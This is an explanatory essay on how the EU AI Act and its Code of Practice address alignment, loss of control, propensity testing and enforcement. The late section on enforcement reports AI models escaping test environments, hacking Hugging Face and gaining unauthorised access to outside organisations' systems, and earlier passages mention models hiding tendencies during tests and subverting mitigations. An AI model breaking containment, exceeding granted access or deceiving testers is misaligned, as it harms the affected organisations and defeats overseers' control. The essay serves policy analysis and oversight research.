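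This reply is strong because a rule requiring providers to run a particular interpretability tool in 2025 could have produced reports that looked scientific but gave regulators little information. Providers would also have found it easy to comply in the hollow way that Hernandez fears.

Hernandez replied with a passage from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei also thought it too early to mandate interpretability. He proposed that governments instead require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Hernandez then agreed with Ariel that even a disclosure requirement would not be very useful in an outcome-based code at this stage, though she hoped for one in the near future.

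Hernandez conceded more than she had to. Ariel argued against *prescribing* interpretability, but a duty to disclose would leave companies free to use it or not. The immaturity of the methods is a much weaker objection to such a duty. A regulator could learn something even from a company reporting that it had tried interpretability and found it no help.

### What the final Code requires

These are the parts of the final safety and security chapter that matter most for alignment.

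| Part of the chapter | What signatories commit to do |
|---|---|
| Commitment 2 | Identify the model's systemic risks, always including four specified ones, and write scenarios for each |
| Measure 3.2 | Test the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects with at least state-of-the-art methods |
| Measure 3.5 | Monitor the model after release and give independent evaluators access to it |
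| Measure 4.1 | Set measurable risk tiers and decide whether each risk is acceptable |
| Commitments 5 and 6 | Put safety mitigations and security mitigations in place |
| Commitment 7 | Report the assessment and the mitigations to the AI Office before release |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four specified risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For loss of control, a provider has to describe how control might fail, test for it, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and report the result. It cannot skip these steps by deciding that the risk is irrelevant to its model. These requirements largely answer Hernandez's complaint about documentation, although by Ariel's account loss of control was already a selected risk in the draft.

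"Propensities" are what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. CSET gives the tendency to hallucinate as an example, and a tendency to pursue aims the developer never intended would be another. Measure 3.2 says signatories *will* evaluate propensities relevant to a systemic risk, and it requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Its examples of methods include "model organisms", an alignment research term for models that researchers train to have a flaw, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it.

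However, Measure 4.1 keeps the kind of optional wording that bothered Hernandez. Providers must define their risk tiers by capabilities, and the tiers "may additionally incorporate model propensities". Two models that are equally good at hacking could therefore fall in the same tier even if one has repeatedly deceived its testers. The provider must still consider the evidence of deception when it decides whether the overall risk is acceptable, but this measure doesn't require it to define an unacceptable level of deception. This may be sensible for now, because capabilities are easier to measure than tendencies, which a model may hide if it recognises a test. But it still gives misalignment less weight in the decision than capability.

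Measure 4.1 helps researchers who work on control. It requires providers to leave a safety margin in case tests are flawed or mitigations fail because someone, or perhaps the model itself, has "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" them.

Measure 3.2 does not include interpretability among its examples of evaluation methods, and neither do the other measures on identifying and analysing risk. The closest substitute is access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Under Measure 3.5, independent evaluators get this access, along with the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. Reading the chain of thought is useful, but it is not interpretability in Hernandez's sense, because the written reasoning may not match what happens inside the model.

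Interpretability could still become an expected part of evaluations without a change to the text. Signatories promise evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". If interpretability methods become a standard way to detect deception, for example, a provider that ignored them would struggle to claim that its tests were state-of-the-art. Ariel's outcome-based approach therefore leaves room for the path Hernandez hoped for, perhaps more than a 2025 list of approved techniques would have. The people who led the work on the chapter also asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years.

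The Code adopts part of Amodei's idea of disclosure. A provider that relied on interpretability to judge a systemic risk would presumably have to say so in its report to the AI Office. The public gets only a summary, from which other companies would learn much less than Amodei wanted.

### What counts as a systemic risk

How far these commitments cover alignment depends on the meaning of "systemic risk", which lawyers haven't settled. Some legal scholars argue that the Act uses the term as a stand-in for uncertainty about what general-purpose models might do, and that it creates more uncertainty than it removes. They seem right about the definition, which sets no threshold for the number of people harmed, the amount of damage or the probability at which a risk becomes systemic.

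The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin says the Code's drafters also "seesawed" on the definition, and that early drafts included infringement of fundamental rights among the specified risks. The final version dropped it, but CSET notes that providers must still look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights.

The definition also covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the safety chapter said it was meant for about 5 to 15 providers. They asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities.

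That reading would keep the duties focused, but it would exclude much of what Hernandez calls safety. One of her examples is a chatbot that gives harmful mental health advice. Much weaker models can do this too, so a provider could argue that the risk isn't specific to the most capable models, even if its own chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. Loss of control fits the definition more easily, because it plausibly becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. Everyday misalignment, where a model flatters, misleads or badly advises its users, is much less certain to count.

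## Whether the duties change what developers do, and how researchers can take part

Even where the duties cover alignment, Hernandez doubts they change how developers build models. She fears performative compliance, in which a company produces the documents regulators want and otherwise carries on as before. In *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, she warned that vague obligations could lead to established practices that are "performative… what I understand as fake".

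### Performative compliance

Her reasons go back to *Scaling AI Regulation*, where she complained that the Act makes developers prove compliance, sets few technical benchmarks and reserves no money for alignment or interpretability research. The last complaint is accurate but a little unfair, because the Act is a product law and the EU funds research through separate programmes such as Horizon Europe.

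Article 55 could still affect research through providers' incentives. A provider that must use state-of-the-art evaluations has a reason to pay for better ones, but also a reason not to, because a better test may find a problem that the provider then has to fix.

In September 2025, Hernandez relayed complaints from people she knew in the Code's working group. They said the drafters kept weakening the text after feedback from the big labs. The experts felt they had to concede or risk a Code that the labs wouldn't sign. She gave no examples, so the claim is hard to check, but it is plausible because companies that can refuse to sign a voluntary text have leverage in negotiating it.

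### The argument of her AGI-ban post

Her fullest account of how companies game rules is in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. It criticises proposals to ban AGI that define it as whatever AI could lead to human extinction, because such a ban could not apply until it was too late. Hernandez expects a real ban to copy the Act, whose Article 5 already prohibits practices such as social scoring. She sees three weaknesses in that model:

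- companies may still develop the prohibited systems internally;
- the penalties are mainly fines;
- the ban takes effect only once a company has deployed the system and the harm is measurable.

Companies can therefore "Goodhart" the rule, which means meeting the measure it uses while defeating its purpose. She compares them to multinationals that avoid tax legally, with audited books, and get away with "maybe 80%" of what the law was meant to stop. She instead wants strict liability for precise "precursor" capabilities, so that a developer would be liable without proof of intent or carelessness. She offers autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception as illustrative examples of these capabilities.

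Her third point about Article 5 is partly wrong. The ban on manipulative systems also covers those that are "reasonably likely to cause" significant harm, and the bans on scraping facial images and on inferring emotions at work require no proof of harm. A company breaks these rules as soon as it puts such a system on the market. The fines are also larger than those for general-purpose models, at up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million.

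The systemic-risk duties start even earlier and don't depend on a catastrophe happening first. A provider may have to notify the Commission before training begins, and signatories of the Code report their risk assessments before release.

Her point about development is much stronger. She noted in her consultation guide that the Act does not cover models used only for research, development or prototyping until their developer releases them. A company that keeps a dangerous model in-house may therefore have no duties for it.

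The Act also does not impose strict liability on providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine them only for an intentional or negligent breach. If a company ran every accepted test and still released a model that copied itself onto other people's servers, it could argue that it had not been negligent, a defence that strict liability would remove.

Hernandez's precedents support this demand less well than she suggests, because she conflates liability before harm with liability without fault. Under EU data protection law, regulators can fine a company for poor security before anyone is harmed, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that they must show intent or negligence. Product liability requires no fault, but it applies only after someone has suffered damage. Only her third example, US export control, comes close to combining the two, and only for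 civil penalties.

She also points to nuclear treaties, which she says succeeded by banning concrete things such as 8 kg of plutonium or missiles that can carry more than 500 kg over 300 km. But international inspectors use the plutonium figure to decide how closely to watch a country's stocks, and the missile figures come from a voluntary export-control arrangement, so neither is a treaty ban. The figures mostly trigger scrutiny, as the Act's compute threshold does.

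### Two replies from readers

Commenters raised several objections to the post. One commenter doubted that people propose outcome-based bans, since most proposals he had seen limited compute or chips. Hernandez conceded that her claim was probably too broad and said she had been describing how advocates talk.

A reader of the Substack version, *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, offered the precise limits she had asked for. That reader's group would ban training any model that

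- has more than 10¹² parameters,
- uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or
- should score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

The reader admitted that these limits might be too strict or too loose and preferred to err on the side of caution. The limits are clear, but GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, so the last one, on MMLU scores, would have banned a model that hundreds of millions of people went on to use without catastrophe. The other two are blunt measures of size, the kind that Hernandez expects companies to game.

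Harold, a lawyer working in Tokyo, argued for the opposite approach and suggested that an AI authority could treat companies as Japan's tax authority does. He said the tax authority deliberately keeps the limits ambiguous and decides for itself when breaking the spirit of the law counts as breaking the law. It publishes answers to companies' questions, but it isn't bound by them if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith.

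Hernandez answered that she could not see this working in Europe without strict liability, and that multinationals would move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules. Harold replied that any global treaty needs the power to catch offshoring. He added that courts constantly make such all-things-considered judgements, and that some legal cultures have come to see loopholes as acceptable to exploit, but only in corporate matters.

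Harold seems to have the stronger argument about the Act. Its duties already rest on open standards such as "state of the art", which are harder to game than a number. Moving development abroad doesn't help a company that still wants to sell the model in Europe. But open standards depend on a regulator with the confidence and expertise to apply them, and EU courts can annul a fine that they think the law didn't clearly support.

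### What the AI Office can do

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had four main powers over providers since August 2026, which 高 lists by article:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order corrective measures, including restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

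The Commission can use its powers in sequence. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that a provider that ignores a request for information gets a second one, and can then be fined for not answering. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models even before release.

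Fines deter some companies more than others. A company with €20 billion in turnover risks at most €600 million, which it might accept to avoid falling behind a rival. A start-up with €100 million in turnover risks €15 million, or 15% of its revenue. Hernandez said that data protection officers in Europe often conclude that large companies weigh the fine against the profit from breaking the rule. A recall makes that calculation harder because the company also loses the sales. Her post on the AGI ban concentrates on fines and doesn't mention recalls, although she had listed them in her consultation guide five months earlier.

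Signing the Code makes supervision more predictable. In the guide, Hernandez said signatories would be less likely to face intrusive audits or extra requests for information, and that the Commission might treat participation as a mitigating factor when setting a fine. The Act is firmer on fines, since Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account. For companies that don't sign, she listed alternatives such as an independent evaluation or a gap analysis comparing their practices with the Code.

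### Would the companies leave?

One commenter on the guide saw little value in any of this, because the leading developers are all outside the EU and could abandon its market if the rules became too burdensome. He argued that in a race to AGI, they would care more about winning than about European sales. If alignment is hard, the race would go on without Europe and could end in catastrophe for everyone. If it is easy, other countries would benefit while Europe fell behind.

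Hernandez replied that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were "the main signatories already". That was wrong in April 2025, when the Code was still a draft. When asked for public evidence, she corrected herself, saying that as she understood it, the companies had expressed willingness to sign but were still lobbying and negotiating. Meta was the only big provider she had heard refuse. The commenter Ariel had told her that he knew of no company that had publicly said it meant to sign.

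Her expectation soon proved correct. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral had signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

So the mass exit has not happened, but companies can also withhold individual products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept its multimodal Llama models out of the EU and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. The commenter also somewhat overstates how committed companies are to racing. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a pause to let safety research catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea.

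His doubt about whether EU rules influence safety policy is harder to dismiss. The companies may have signed because the Code asked for little that they weren't already doing. Ariel thought most of the third draft was in line with the companies' existing safety policies.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, says that when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, it expected companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the Code or met the requirements of the Code's three chapters another way. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions on Article 55.

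Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people, or an AI itself, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release, so its questions concern practice as well as paperwork. The Commission sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies. That is weak evidence for Hernandez's fear that the regime would favour copyright over safety, because every provider has copyright duties and only a few have systemic-risk duties.

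By then, the AI Office had a more serious problem. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its AI had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. All three developers had signed the Code, and the duties had applied for about a year, but formal compliance had evidently not enabled them to contain their models reliably.

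A Commission spokesman responded by telling the providers to "get their house in order". He also raised the possibility of a recall, which the Commission had not done before in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

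The outcome of the investigation may depend on the gap Hernandez identified. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the regulator's authority. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial to gather data, which doesn't seem to cover an accidental escape. The companies' case would be weaker for any model already on sale in the EU when it escaped. If the lawyers are right, the Act is weakest during testing, when developers know least about what a new model will do.

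According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from "a corporate blog post". Euractiv reports that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so the reporting duty had some effect, though perhaps late.

Capacity is another weakness. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The AI Office seems not to have fined a provider or restricted a model by early December 2026. So far, the clearest change is that companies now have to answer detailed questions about safety, which is useful but does not yet amount to changing how they build models.

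### Openings for researchers

Hernandez's remedy for hollow rules is to get people who understand alignment involved in writing and applying them. In April 2025 she asked researchers to answer five questions in the Commission's consultation:

1. Is training compute a good enough proxy for generality or risk, and what would be better?
2. How should regulators define and detect new capabilities that call for reclassifying or re-evaluating a model?
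3. Which evaluations or interpretability audits should count as mitigating systemic risk?
4. How might fine-tuning and similar work create hidden alignment risks at moderate levels of compute?
5. How could the Code require more than documentation, for example research into how models work inside, or controls after deployment?

These are good questions, though the third and fifth belonged with the Code. On the first, the Commission kept compute as its main criterion.

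The Scientific Panel established by Article 68 offered a more lasting role, with 60 places. Hernandez shared the call for applicants in *Musings from a Lawyer turned AI Safety researcher (ShortForm)*. Terms were two years and renewable. At least 80% of members had to be citizens of EU or European Economic Area countries, and none could have financial ties to a provider of general-purpose models. The listed areas of expertise included deception, self-replication and "alignment drift", so alignment researchers were eligible. The work is part-time, and members may continue their independent research.

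The Commission may also appoint panel members to evaluate a model, but the panel was slow to start. Applications closed in September 2025, and the panel held its second regular meeting, its first in person, on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Researchers who missed both openings have other ways to take part that Hernandez could not list in 2025. Anyone can now file a complaint with the AI Office about a suspected breach by a model provider, and people who work with providers can use a confidential whistleblower channel. The Code's provisions on outside evaluators may matter more, since they could give researchers access to the models.

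Hernandez's most original proposal is to work through company lawyers. In a note to her AGI-ban post, she writes that lawyers in large firms and in-house roles can delay deals, rewrite contracts and demand transparency in ways that policymakers often cannot. If a law has a loophole, an in-house lawyer will look for it, and she says she does not want to make that job easier for "people like me".

She helped promote an event based on this idea, the AI Safety Law-a-thon, which the group AI-Plans held in London and online on 25–26 October 2025. Each team paired a lawyer with a technical safety researcher to work on problems drawn from real legal bottlenecks. Hernandez suspected that most law firms advising on AI deals looked at intellectual property and privacy but never asked whether a model's behaviour might drift and "blow up the contract six months after signing".

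For example, a bank buying access to a model could have its lawyer insist on seeing the safety evaluations, on notice before the provider changes the model, and on a right to end the contract if the model's behaviour gets worse. This requires no regulator, and the provider has to respond if it wants the sale. But smaller customers usually have to accept standard terms, and a lawyer's job is to protect the client. The bank's lawyer therefore has much more reason to bargain over a chatbot that misleads the bank's customers than over a risk that falls mostly on everyone else, such as a model escaping during the developer's own tests.
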